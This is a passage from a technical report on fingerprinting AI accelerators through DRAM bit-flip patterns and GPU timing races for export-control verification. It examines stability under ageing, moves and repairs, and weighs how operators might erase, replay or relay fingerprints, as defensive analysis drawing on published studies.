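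Tehranipoor considered this much better than expected. But the figures measure how steady the bits were on each date, not how many still had their original values. She also found that start-up values in a newer DDR2 chip were unsuitable for identification, so the result is weak evidence about modern memory.

The nearest evidence from a longer test under normal conditions is for SRAM, the processor's own fast memory. *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) reports two years of continuous measurements, in which the average share of bits that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, an increase of about a fifth. An earlier study using accelerated ageing estimated a rise from 5.3% to 7.2%, or more than a third. Accelerated tests may therefore exaggerate normal wear. However, SRAM stores data differently, so its rate of ageing can't be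 applied to DRAM.

The table compares these tests with an accelerator that stays in service for five years.

| Test | Memory | Length | Share of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venugopalan and colleagues | Ten DDR4 modules | 10 days | 0.5% |
| *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* | LPDDR4 | 30 days | 1.6% |
| Yağlıkçı and colleagues | One DDR4 module | 68 days | 3.7% |
| Tehranipoor | Three older DRAM chips | 17 months | 28% |
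| *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF* | SRAM | 2 years | 40% |

Two of the DRAM tests used heat or constant hammering to increase wear, so the chips wore more than they would have in the same period of normal use. Neither study gives an equivalent number of years in a data centre.

Taking fingerprints could itself contribute to ageing. Venugopalan and colleagues warn that constant hammering might wear out memory, but a few readings a year would involve a tiny fraction of the 68 days of hammering in Yağlıkçı and colleagues' test.

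If ageing changes the fingerprint gradually, a verifier could store a new reference after each successful inspection, so that the next reading would have to match only the most recent pattern. Inspections would have to be frequent enough that the pattern is still recognisable each time. Determining how frequent would require measuring the same accelerators repeatedly over several years, at a controlled temperature and without removing them.

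## Does the fingerprint survive a restart, a move or a repair?

In the few published tests, which used DDR4 modules in desktop computers, restarting the computer did not harm the fingerprint, but removing and reinserting a module often did. An accelerator's memory doesn't plug into a socket, so its fingerprint may survive a move better, but nobody appears to have measured one before and after a move. Repairs can also change the fingerprint, because some replace the cells it depends on.

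### Restarting and refitting a memory module

Venugopalan and colleagues measured ten DDR4 modules, six from one manufacturer and four from another, once a day for ten days without removing them from their desktops. Accuracy, precision and recall fluctuated slightly but did not decline, even though the researchers never changed the matching threshold.

They then tested all 98 modules over two weeks, and again over four. With only 12 desktops, they had to re-seat the modules (take them out and put them back) between measurements. Precision hardly changed, but recall fell sharply. The threshold was a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns have no cell in common, so the missed modules' new patterns had little in common with their earlier ones. Other thresholds improved recall only by allowing more false matches.

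To separate the effect of re-seating from that of time, the researchers took six identical modules and measured each twice within a few minutes.

| Between the two measurements | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Restart | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Re-seating, which also requires a restart | 91.67% | 95.83% | 50% |

A few minutes is too short for ageing to matter, so re-seating is the likely cause. But the test covered only six modules, and a recall of 50% presumably means that three of them went unrecognised. If re-seating made no difference, three failures spread at random over the table's 18 genuine comparisons would all land in the last row about once in 41 times. Re-seating therefore probably has an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Three failures out of six are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 12%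 to 88%, and six successes out of six restarts are compatible with a true recall as low as 54%.

Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that a re-seated module sits slightly differently in its socket. This would change the wiring's electrical properties, such as resistance and capacitance, and so change which cells flip. They did not measure the wiring, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. They conclude that the fingerprint belongs to the whole system, not just the DRAM, and Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their DDR4 tests.

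### The same module in another computer

A module that moves to another computer keeps its weak cells, but tests on the new computer may not reveal the same ones. In the closest test of this, Gerlach, Thomas and colleagues (2023, *A Rowhammer Reproduction Study Using the Blacksmith Fuzzer*) moved three DDR4 modules of the same model between four desktops with the same model of processor, mainboard and power supply. The desktops stood in one room and ran the same software with factory settings. Each time, the researchers hammered the same 256 megabytes of the module in the same way.

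In the most extreme case, a module averaged 13,282 flips on three of the machines and none on the fourth. A verifier who had enrolled the module on one of the first three would have had no flips to compare on the fourth.

Some of this may be noise, because the results often varied even when the module stayed in the same machine. Gerlach and colleagues measured each combination of module and machine three times and compared the lists of rows with flips. For one module, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.82 to 0.89 between runs on the first machine, but on the second machine two of the three pairs of runs had no rows in common.

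The fingerprint still depended more on the module than on the machine. If an index above 0.5 counts as a match, no comparison between different modules produced one. Comparing each of the three modules with itself across six possible pairs of machines gives 18 comparisons, and only six of these matched, even with the most favourable of several hammering methods, so in this test a move often made a module unrecognisable. The test compared rows, which makes different modules look more alike than comparing individual cells would.

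Gerlach and colleagues suspect small manufacturing differences in the other parts of the computer. Two processors of the same model may adjust their speed slightly differently, for example, and mainboards and power supplies vary too. They did not test these possible causes separately.

### Reinstalling software

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't affect the cells or the wiring. Li and colleagues still recognised a desktop after a reinstall, but they tested only one. The main risk is that the new system gives the measuring program a different part of the memory, which has its own pattern.

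Venugopalan and colleagues found that Linux rarely changed where it placed the large memory blocks they used. When the placement does change, the verifier can gradually extend the reference. Suppose the reference holds 64 regions and a visit covers 64, only one of which is already on file. That one region is enough to identify the module, so the verifier can add the other 63. The reference then covers 127 regions, which makes an overlap more likely next time.

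New software can also change settings that affect the reading, such as the processor's speed or whether ECC is on. On a GPU, a new driver might put the data in a different part of memory. An inspector should therefore check the settings and the data's location before concluding that the hardware has changed.

The best evidence from a working data centre comes from *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures* (Tian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). The researchers rented Amazon Web Services servers with one, two and eight FPGA cards, 60 times each, and started a new virtual machine every time. Each card had its own DDR4 memory, and with ECC off they measured which cells decayed in two minutes. Across 660 measurements they found only 86 different cards.

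Amazon hides the cards' identifiers, so the researchers could recognize cards only by their fingerprints, and a card whose pattern had changed would have counted as a new one. But in the test of single-card servers, the comparison scores fell into two clear groups, one close to 0 and the other between 0.5 and 1. On the eight-card servers, the same eight cards always reappeared together and in the same order. If fingerprints had often failed to match after a new rental, some cards in a familiar set would have looked new.

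These cards resemble data-centre accelerators more than desktop modules do, since they stay in fixed slots and keep the same memory. The test supports the idea that a decay fingerprint survives a fresh start in software. It didn't include a physical move, and its method relied on a feature of Amazon's FPGA service that left the memory powered but without refresh.

### Moving an accelerator

Soldered or packaged memory stays in the accelerator in everyday use. If Venugopalan and colleagues are right that re-seating a module changes its contact with the socket, this memory should avoid that problem.

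But technicians do re-seat whole accelerators. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from a company that sells GPU servers, lists re-seating as one fix for cards that a machine doesn't detect. Re-seating disturbs the connection between the accelerator and its host, but not the one between the processor and its memory.

A change of host should also matter less than it did for desktop modules. Much of what Gerlach and colleagues suspected of affecting the bit flips, including the processor and its memory controller, moves with the memory, as does much of the circuitry that regulates the memory's voltage. The new host can still supply power and cooling differently, and both can affect the accelerator's temperature and speed. In an encouraging test of cooling, reported in the 2025 conference version of FP-Rowhammer, the researchers recognised all ten DDR4 modules when the air around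 the desktops went from 15 to 40 °C. The divergence between readings of the same module was 0.48 to 0.57, so the patterns had changed considerably, but the divergence between different modules was still above 0.80.

All of this is inference from other hardware. Whether the fingerprint survives a move matters because nearly every accelerator in a registry would move at least once. Tee and Happel propose registering chips before sale and measuring them again in the buyer's hands, though they would fingerprint the processor, not the memory. If the bit-flip pattern changed between the factory and the data centre, many honest owners would fail their first inspection.

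A manufacturer could test fairly cheaply whether moving an accelerator changes its fingerprint. It could measure a few dozen accelerators of one model, move half of them to different servers, leave the others in place and measure them all again. The accelerators left in place would show how much the readings vary without a move, which Gerlach and colleagues' results suggest could be a lot.

### Row remapping

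NVIDIA's recent GPUs can repair their own memory, and each repair changes part of the fingerprint. Every bank of DRAM has a few spare rows. When a row becomes unreliable, the GPU redirects its address to a spare, a process called row remapping. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that the change takes effect when the GPU resets and is permanent. The feature began with the Ampere generation, and NVIDIA's *GPU Memory Error Management* confirms that it covers the A100 and H100, both of which use HBM.

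Older GPUs instead stop using a faulty page of memory, and can retire up to 64 pages this way. Programs can no longer reach the cells in a retired page, so the fingerprint loses any flips there. Row remapping keeps the old address readable, but the data comes from a spare row with its own weak cells, so the verifier sees some flips vanish and others appear.

There are limits to how much of the memory can change in this way. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, the GPU raises a failure flag in any of three cases:

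- a bank that already has eight remapped rows needs another because of an uncorrectable error;
- a row that the GPU has already remapped fails again;
- the GPU has made 512 remappings for uncorrectable errors.

If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the failure, the owner can return the GPU.

The effect on a match depends on how many rows the verifier measures. Suppose the region has R rows, the GPU has replaced k of them, each row contributes the same number of flips, and every other flip recurs perfectly. The old and new lists then share the flips from R − k rows, while k old rows and k new ones appear on only one list each. The highest possible Jaccard index is

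J = (R − k) / (R + k)

The table applies this to a whole bank of the HBM2 chips described earlier and to the smaller regions that FP-Rowhammer measured in DDR4.

| Rows measured | Rows replaced | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (a bank of HBM2) | 8 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

Row remapping therefore has little effect on a verifier who measures a whole bank, but it could ruin a match based on a few rows. The fingerprint may lose more than the formula suggests, because the replaced rows are likely to have many weak cells, which contribute most to the fingerprint. Measuring several regions in different banks would protect the match. A mismatch confined to a few rows would suggest a remapping, because a different accelerator would fail to match almost everywhere.

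The verifier can also check how many rows the GPU has replaced. The count is stored in a small permanent memory on the card, and software can read it, according to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*. It includes replacements recorded since the last reset, which may not yet have taken effect. Large operators already watch for such repairs. Facebook Research's *row_remap* documents an automatic check for pending or failed remappings, which it treats as a sign that a GPU needs a reset or replacement. If the count has risen by three since enrolment, the verifier should expect changes in about three rows. The verifier can't tell which rows from the count alone, but might be able to from the driver's log of uncorrectable errors.

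Taking a Rowhammer fingerprint could trigger row remapping if ECC is on. *GPUThor* reports an average of one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000 with ECC on. Nine such errors in one bank would qualify the GPU for return as defective. With ECC off, the GPU can't detect these errors, so they wouldn't trigger remapping.

### Replacing a whole memory channel

Some newer GPUs can replace a whole memory channel, which contains many banks, rather than just a row. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, select Blackwell products have spare channels. After two remappings in one bank, the next uncorrectable error there makes the GPU try to swap the channel for a spare, and the swap takes effect after a restart. A reference taken only from the replaced channel would then be useless, so a verifier would need references from several channels.

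A memory repair has already caused some NVIDIA GPUs to fail a security check. On some Hopper GPUs, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently disable a faulty HBM3 channel, which keeps the GPU usable and avoids the return. NVIDIA warned that this changes the physical measurements checked by remote attestation. Older drivers did not accept the new values as legitimate, so repaired GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and said the failures did not indicate a security breach.

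This was a problem with stored expectations, and NVIDIA could fix it because it had designed the repair and could release newer drivers that accepted the result. But nobody can calculate in advance which cells of a spare row or channel will be weak, so after a large repair someone trusted would have to measure the memory again.

### When is a repaired accelerator the same device?

Many repairs replace the accelerator. Exxact describes replacement as the most common proven fix once a technician has traced a fault to the card. Server makers may also design for replacement in larger units. Lenovo's *GPU board assembly replacement (trained technician only)* explains how to replace a server's entire GPU board assembly. If the assembly carries several accelerators, one repair changes several fingerprints.

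NVIDIA's warranty on its own-brand graphics cards covers repair or, if that is impossible, replacement with parts or products that may be refurbished. A refurbished card could already have a fingerprint on file under its first owner. An inspector who found the card elsewhere might suspect an illegal resale unless the manufacturer had recorded the exchange.

For export control, a repaired accelerator should count as the same device only if it keeps its original processor, since the processor supplies the computing power that the rules restrict. A memory fingerprint is then supporting evidence, and it can change even though the processor is the same or still match after the processor has been replaced.

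| Repair | Effect on the memory fingerprint | Same accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| A few remapped rows | Small local changes | Yes |
| A replaced memory channel | That channel no longer matches | Yes |
| New GDDR6 chips beside the old processor | The new chips do not match | Yes |
| A new processor beside the old GDDR6 chips | Still matches, if the new processor reads the chips in the same way | No |
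| A new package with processor and HBM | Nothing matches | No |
| A whole new accelerator | Nothing matches | No |

The third and fourth rows are the difficult cases. Replacing all the GDDR6 chips would erase the fingerprint even though the accelerator is legally the same, and replacing the processor could preserve the fingerprint of an accelerator that no longer exists. A device key in the processor would settle both cases, provided the key was still secret. The decision is easier with HBM because a repair shop would normally replace the processor and its memory together.

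Replacing some of the GDDR6 chips is less of a problem if the verifier has enrolled each chip separately. On a card with 12 chips, 11 would still match after a single replacement, and the verifier could enrol the new one. But if the owner replaced one chip a year and the verifier always compared the card with its latest reference, the card would pass every inspection, even once none of its original memory was left. The verifier could track how much of the original memory remained by keeping the first enrolment and a record of each repair.

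## Could an operator erase or fake the fingerprint?

Heat, re-seating and repairs can change a DRAM fingerprint, so an operator could probably spoil one deliberately. Faking one should be very hard if the verifier takes the measurement, but easy if the verifier relies on data from the operator's computer. Most of the evidence comes from development boards and desktop computers. Nobody appears to have tested a DRAM fingerprint on an accelerator against an operator trying to cheat.

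Tampering can leave the verifier with no usable pattern, leave it with a pattern that no longer matches the reference, or make it accept an answer that came from somewhere other than the accelerator being checked. Either of the first two results is enough for a smuggler, but an operator who has secretly sold a declared accelerator needs the verifier to accept a false answer.

### Who takes the measurement?

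A program has to find the bit flips in memory and report their positions, and whoever controls the computer decides whether that program runs and what it sends. Schaller and colleagues used the boot loader, which runs before the operating system, to read their DDR2 Rowhammer PUF, and note that a kernel module could also do it. The machine's owner fully controls both the boot loader and the kernel.

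Most published designs assume that nobody has tampered with the computer's output. In Li and colleagues' scheme, each DDR4 desktop measures itself and returns the result. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the fingerprinter can run an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the user's machine. Their threat model doesn't include a user who alters the program's output, even though one use they suggest is banning cheaters from online games, and cheaters would have a strong motive to alter it.

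| Setting | Who controls the computer | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider checks its own racks | The provider | Its own staff and software |
| A customer checks a rented accelerator | The cloud provider | The provider's settings and reports |
| A regulator checks an accelerator remotely | The operator | The operator's software, unless the hardware protects the measurement |
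| An inspector visits a data centre | The inspector, if the operator hands over the machine | The firmware already on the machine |
| A laboratory examines a seized accelerator | The laboratory | That nobody altered the memory beforehand |

The remote check is the weakest of these because the operator being inspected takes the measurements. An on-site inspector can start the machine from a trusted drive, but the operator still controls the firmware on the accelerator and its host.

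### Losing the pattern by accident or on purpose

Ordinary security measures can hide the pattern unintentionally. In August 2026, OSG (2026), which serves sites that share computing power for research, passed on NVIDIA's advice about *GPUThor*, which was to turn on ECC wherever a GPU supports it and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping. Turning on ECC hides nearly all of a GDDR6 card's bit flips from a verifier, whether the operator does it for security or to avoid identification.

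A careful operator might also refuse to allow the measurement. A program that takes a Rowhammer fingerprint works much like a Rowhammer attack and could set off the same alarms. Venugopalan and colleagues report that fingerprinting also crashed some of their test computers, though rarely, possibly because it flipped bits in memory that the operating system was using.

Turning ECC off brings the pattern back, but stronger Rowhammer defences are harder to undo. Mutlu and Kim list Apple, HP, Cisco, Lenovo and IBM among the companies that responded to Rowhammer with updates that refresh memory more often. In the 2014 tests they review, preventing every flip would have required 7.8 times the normal refresh rate, so a smaller increase could remove only some of the flips. A verifier who enrolled a machine before such an update might not recognise the machine afterwards.

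Mutlu and Kim favour a different defence, in which the memory occasionally refreshes a row's neighbours at random when a program uses that row. If a program hammers a row heavily, the memory is then almost certain to refresh the neighbours before their bits flip. They found that this slowed computers by less than 0.75%, and they note that stacked memory such as HBM could easily include it in the layer of logic beneath the memory dies. If a manufacturer did this well, accelerators with the new memory would have no Rowhammer fingerprint, though a fingerprint based on decay would survive. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a complete defence against Rowhammer would also defeat their method.

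### Changing the pattern

A pattern can also remain readable but stop matching the recorded fingerprint. The operator controls most of the accidental causes, including cooling, processor speed and who carries out repairs. Zeitouni, Gens and Sadeghi (2018) showed in *It's Hammer Time* that an attacker could also deliberately alter the response of a Rowhammer PUF, which according to Mutlu and Kim left the device unidentifiable.

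The GPU's repair system could not erase much of the pattern. Even 512 row remappings, enough for NVIDIA to treat the GPU as faulty, would affect only about 0.01% of the 4.2 million rows in a single HBM2 stack.

A verifier can't tell from a mismatched DRAM fingerprint alone whether anyone caused the mismatch deliberately. When repaired Hopper GPUs failed attestation, NVIDIA told customers to contact their security teams to confirm that the cause was a known hardware change. The verifier would need similar confirmation, such as a repair record from someone other than the operator.

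### Is a missing answer suspicious?

One reply is that an operator who hides a fingerprint draws attention. A check is useful if it gives the regulator a reason to visit, even if it doesn't prove that an accelerator is gone. IAPS and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* make a similar case for location checks, which could help regulators decide where to investigate.

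How well a fingerprint check works depends on how often it rejects accelerators the operator still has. If an operator declared 10,000 accelerators and secretly sold ten, then at FP-Rowhammer's best recall on DDR4, about 294 of the remaining accelerators would fail the check along with the ten missing ones. Only about 3% of the failures would be missing accelerators.

A second measurement could help a great deal if honest failures happen at random. About nine of the 294 would fail again, so the missing ten would be among only about 19 accelerators still unrecognised. But if the failures have a lasting cause, such as warmer air or a repair, the same accelerators will keep failing. If the operator turns on ECC across the whole site, all 10,000 will fail and the missing ten won't stand out.

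The verifier and the operator would therefore have to agree on the conditions in advance. On GDDR6 cards, for example, the operator could agree to turn ECC off during an inspection, so that refusing would be a clear breach. Without such a rule, an operator could justify refusing by truthfully saying that NVIDIA recommends keeping ECC on.

Some accelerators can't answer a remote check because they are offline, for example in data centres with no connection to outside networks. A missing response from these sites is normal, so an inspector has to visit. The Center for AI Safety points out that the Chip Security Act's option of periodic on-site audits protects such offline deployments.

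The reply also fails for an accelerator that investigators already have. If customs officers seize one with no serial number and no usable pattern, they know that something is wrong, but they can't use the fingerprint to find the original buyer.

### Copying the memory and copying the answer

Copying the memory itself is very hard because nobody can choose which cells will be weak. A manufacturer could keep making chips in the hope of finding a match, but two average regions in the DDR4 tests, with 711 flips each, would share only about one flip by chance. Even an approximate match, with several hundred flips in common, would be far too unlikely to find this way.

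An operator can easily copy the answer to a check. Each position in such a region takes 19 bits to record, so the full list of 711 positions takes about 1.7 kilobytes. Tee and Happel describe this problem for GPU fingerprints in general. If the verifier has only one fingerprint on file for each GPU, an adversary can save the answer to the first check, move the GPU and send the saved answer to every later check.

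Real measurements vary slightly each time, so the verifier could reject an exact repeat of an earlier answer, though this would catch only the crudest fakes.

### Fresh challenges

The usual safeguard against replaying a recorded response is to use a different challenge each time. Tee and Happel propose measuring each GPU's responses to many random challenges before it is sold. For each later check, the verifier picks one of these challenges and never reuses it. This works only if an adversary can't guess the challenges in advance and can't work out the right response by simulating the GPU or studying responses from other GPUs.

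A fresh challenge for a DRAM fingerprint mainly means testing a new region of memory. Changing the waiting time adds little, because an operator who knows which cells decay within two minutes already knows most of those that decay within one.

Researchers disagree about how predictable the responses are. Zeitouni and colleagues also showed that an attacker could predict a DRAM PUF's responses after observing only a few challenges and their responses, and concluded that DRAM may not be suitable for PUFs. But Capoferri, Barenghi and colleagues found in *Characterization of the Stability of DRAM Read Disturbances* that flip patterns in DDR5 were essentially independent from one row to the next within a bank. If that holds for accelerator memory, knowing the flip patterns of some rows would not help an operator predict the rest.

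An operator who can't predict the answers could still record them all in advance, because a card has a limited number of memory regions. A 48-gigabyte card has 24,576 regions of two megabytes. At three minutes per region, the speed of the slowest FP-Rowhammer version on DDR4, recording all of them would take about 51 days. That is too long for a routine enrolment, but an operator may have the card for years. A device key doesn't have this weakness, because it can sign a practically unlimited number of different challenges.

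The verifier protects itself by checking many regions at once. Suppose it chooses 50 regions at random and requires at least 45 to match. If each region of the right accelerator matches 97% of the time, an honest operator will pass more than 99% of checks. The table shows the chance of passing for an operator who no longer has the accelerator and can only use recorded answers.

| Share of regions the operator has recorded | Chance of passing |
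|---|---|
| 50% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 75% | About 0.3% |
| 90% | About 38% |
| 100% | More than 99% |

An operator can defeat the check with a nearly complete record, but a partial one is of little use. These figures assume that regions fail independently and that the operator can't find out which regions the verifier has enrolled. An operator who knew would need to record only those regions.

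Fresh challenges also make enrolment take longer. If the verifier inspects an accelerator four times a year for five years and uses 50 new regions each time, it must enrol 1,000 regions, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. The fastest FP-Rowhammer version could do it in about an hour and a quarter, but with more errors.

An operator could also forward a fresh challenge to a live accelerator in another country, which can answer it correctly. Timing the reply may not expose this, since Tee and Happel warn that an adversary might speed up the fingerprint measurement to make up for the extra distance. Cutting 1% from the time that the fastest version of FP-Rowhammer needs for one region would hide a detour of about 4,500 kilometres.

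### Keeping the references secret

Li and colleagues assume that both the challenges and the stored fingerprints stay secret. That would be hard to guarantee for a registry that several governments, inspectors or companies might use. Anyone who copied the stored fingerprints would have the correct answers to future checks.

A registry of device keys is much safer to share, because it contains only public keys. The fingerprint registry has to contain the patterns themselves, or enough information to compare them with a noisy new measurement.

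If the stored fingerprints leaked, the owner couldn't choose new weak cells. The verifier could enrol memory regions it had never measured, but only if it could reach the accelerator and trust the new measurement. The leak would matter less to an inspector who had the accelerator at hand and read its memory themselves, because the operator couldn't substitute a recorded answer.

### Trusted measurement

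Secret references and fresh challenges achieve little if the verifier can't trust the measurement. Verifying claims about computing generally raises this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) covers evidence of how an AI cluster is used, not memory patterns, but its verifier also has to check that the other side could not have tampered with how the evidence was produced. Possible protections include trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas inside a processor, and tamper-proof enclosures.

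A trusted execution environment could in principle measure the fingerprint and sign the result, so that the operator could not change it unnoticed. But the signature would depend on a device key, and the main argument for using a fingerprint is that someone might extract that key. An operator with the key could also sign a false fingerprint, so in a remote check of this kind the fingerprint would add little protection against key extraction.

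The memory module could also make the measurement itself. Capoferri and colleagues, some of them at the memory manufacturer Micron, say their analysis would enable a PUF contained entirely in a DDR5 module. The host's software would then have no part in the measurement, but it would still carry the answer to the verifier, so the module would have to respond to fresh challenges or protect its answer in some other way. The approach needs new hardware, which rules it out for most accelerators already in use.

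Physical inspection avoids most of these difficulties. If an inspector controls the machine and measures the memory directly, the operator can't substitute a recording without interfering with the firmware or the inspector's equipment. The fingerprint then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the device key. However, inspectors must either visit every data centre or have randomly chosen accelerators returned to a laboratory.

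### The "non-tamperable" claim

*Leveraging Rowhammer for Physically Unique and Non-tamperable Device Identification* addresses a narrower problem than its title seems to suggest. The researchers wanted to tie software to individual industrial control systems, including older ones that lack a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip that stores keys). They tested the method on consumer PCs with DDR4 memory.

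Their fingerprint is a statistical description of where errors occur. They compare a new measurement with the reference by using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new measurement, μ is the average at enrolment, and S describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With only one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a device averaged 700 flips with a standard deviation of 20, a measurement of 760 flips would be at a distance of 3.

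The researchers conclude that nobody can transfer the identity by moving the memory modules to another machine, because the errors also depend on the rest of the computer. The project's summary doesn't explain why any other kind of tampering would fail. Neither the summary nor the paper's abstract mentions a computer that returns a recorded answer or reports a false one.

Other DDR4 tests only partly support even the narrower claim. Li and colleagues used the same module in three computers and got fingerprints that did not match. But when Gerlach and colleagues compared each module with itself on different machines, a third of the comparisons still matched. Both studies used different fingerprints from the one used in Upper Austria, so they don't refute the claim, but they suggest that a module may still match after it is moved.

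This dependence on the whole computer can be a disadvantage for a regulator. A smuggler may want to lose a machine's identity, which is easier if the fingerprint breaks when the hardware around the memory changes. The dependence does protect software from someone who wants to carry an identity to another machine, but moving the memory is a less likely threat on accelerators than on desktop computers.

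### Tests on accelerators

Researchers have tested only a few parts of this problem on accelerators, and none of the tests involved a DRAM fingerprint.

| Question | Closest evidence | Tested on an accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Can ECC hide the bit flips? | *GPUThor*, with GDDR6 | Yes, on an RTX A6000 |
| Can an honest repair cause an identity check to fail? | NVIDIA's notice about HBM3 repairs | Yes, but the check was attestation |
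| Can someone alter the pattern until it no longer matches? | Zeitouni and colleagues, on a Rowhammer PUF | No |
| Can someone predict answers to new challenges? | Zeitouni and colleagues, on DRAM PUFs | No |
| Does the match fail if the memory moves? | DDR4 modules in desktop computers | No |
| Can a host pass off a recorded DRAM pattern as a new one? | No published test found | No |

Tee and Happel used different challenges on NVIDIA H200s, but to fingerprint the processor rather than the memory. They left open whether an adversary could simulate the GPU or speed up the measurement. They expect that answering this would take several rounds of red-teaming, in which one group attacks the method and another improves it, and that inside knowledge of the GPU's design would help greatly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Arslan, who considers PUFs a possible way to identify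 chips but wants more research on their security and feasibility.

A test for DRAM could start with GDDR6 workstation cards, since they produce enough flips. One team, the verifiers, would enrol several dozen cards of the same model. Another team would control the host computers and try to stop cards being recognised or pass one card off as another. The organisers should also include cards that had undergone ordinary repairs, software updates or temperature changes, without telling the verifiers which ones. The test would measure how often the verifiers detected cheating and how often they accused an honest operator.

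## Do fingerprints taken from the processor work better?

For AI accelerators, fingerprints taken from the processor currently look more promising than DRAM fingerprints. They have been measured on data-centre GPUs, do not depend on a memory fault, and identify the part that export controls focus on. But the tests have been small and short, and nobody appears to have published a test in which a data-centre GPU was restarted or moved between measurements.

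### A race inside the chip

In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed replacing device keys with a fingerprint based on how a GPU divides its work among streaming multiprocessors (SMs), small processors that run side by side. An H200 has 132 SMs. During a measurement, the SMs race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it found there. The SMs have the same design, but the order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip. Tiny manufacturing differences probably cause this, though Tee and Happel improved their method by trial and error and do not explain the exact mechanism.

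To compare two fingerprints, they add up the differences between the recorded numbers:

d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Suppose a GPU has only four SMs. At enrolment, the SMs of accelerator A record 2, 0, 3, 1 and those of accelerator B record 0, 3, 1, 2. A later measurement gives 2, 1, 3, 0. Its distance, the sum of the absolute differences, is 2 from A and 8 from B, so the accelerator is probably A. A real fingerprint combines many rounds of the race.

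To prevent replay, the verifier can send a different challenge, which changes how each SM takes part in the race. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 challenges, different challenges produced clearly different fingerprints.

### The test on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace Vast.ai and ran two challenges ten times on each, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and challenge, they used eight runs as references and tried to identify the GPU from the other two by choosing the GPU with the closest reference. This was right 98.8% of the time from a single run (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. Using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

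These intervals are about what 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs would give, but all the runs came from the same 24 GPUs. If each GPU counted as only one test, the lower limit for the 100% result would be about 86%.

The test also included no unregistered GPUs. Because the system always chose the closest reference, it would have identified an unregistered GPU as one of the 24 registered ones. A verifier would need a threshold for rejecting poor matches, and the study does not report a false match rate for any threshold.

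Accuracy in a larger fleet is hard to predict because it depends on what caused the errors. If each wrong GPU had the same small, independent chance of matching more closely than the right one, single-run accuracy would fall below 60% among 1,000 GPUs. If the errors came from occasional bad runs, accuracy might barely fall, and repeating the measurement would correct most mistakes. Occasional bad runs are a plausible cause, since some runs differed a lot from others on the same GPU.

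Tee and Happel say their method still needs testing on more GPUs and challenges, at different temperatures, after transport and power cycling, and against a determined adversary. The study doesn't report how much the duration varied, and a variation of only 1% would add 2,900 kilometres of uncertainty to a timed location check.

Enrolment would at least be quick. A weekly check over five years would use 260 challenges, and eight reference runs per challenge would take about 100 minutes in total for each GPU.

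### Earlier fingerprints from web browsers

Much of this work began as research on online privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could distinguish computers with identical GPUs. The method gives a slow task to selected parts of the GPU and quick tasks to the rest, so the total time depends mainly on the selected parts. Repeating this with different parts produces a list of times that serves as the fingerprint.

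The July 2026 journal version, *DrawnApart*, by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, reports laboratory tests on 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. Accuracy was 95.8% among ten computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs, but at best 63.7% among 23 computers with the same Intel graphics. The classifier needed nearly 500 measurements per device to reach its best accuracy.

The method did much worse outside the laboratory. Over seven months, the researchers collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices. In one test, they stored each device's first ten fingerprints and tried to recognise the device later. The closest match was correct only 9.2% of the time, compared with the 0.05% expected from guessing. That is accurate enough to help track people when combined with other information, but far too inaccurate to identify an accelerator by itself.

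The journal version also gives some evidence on stability. Over more than 130 days, fingerprints from the same device drifted slightly but on average stayed much more alike than fingerprints from different devices. Restarting was a bigger problem. Among ten computers with older Intel graphics, accuracy after a restart was 50.3%, compared with 93% in the main test. Some computers kept their fingerprints, while the fingerprints of others changed considerably. In the FP-Rowhammer restart test, however, all six DDR4 modules still matched.

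Software updates can also reduce accuracy. A classifier trained on one version of the Chrome browser was about 90% accurate on closely related versions but only about 60% accurate on the next major release. Training it on both releases restored the accuracy. A GPU driver update might affect an accelerator fingerprint in a similar way, so a verifier should test for this before relying on the fingerprint. Temperatures from 26.4 to 37 °C had no effect, but Laor and colleagues did not test a wider range or control the GPU's voltage.

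Laor and Oren (2025), in *Poster*, presented LockedApart, a later browser method that records the order in which parts of the GPU gain access to a shared resource instead of measuring timing. On six computers with GTX 1650 GPUs, it was 16 times faster than DrawnApart and 1.5 times as accurate in Chrome. Laor and Oren left the effect of time on the fingerprints to future work.

Tee and Happel built directly on AtomicIncrement, a counter race that Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz developed for browsers in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (2025). It recognised devices from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Across more than two million fingerprints, the accuracy was stable under various device conditions. Tee and Happel's refined version may do better, but this result suggests that near-perfect accuracy among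 24 GPUs may not carry over to a large fleet.

### Maps of delays inside the chip

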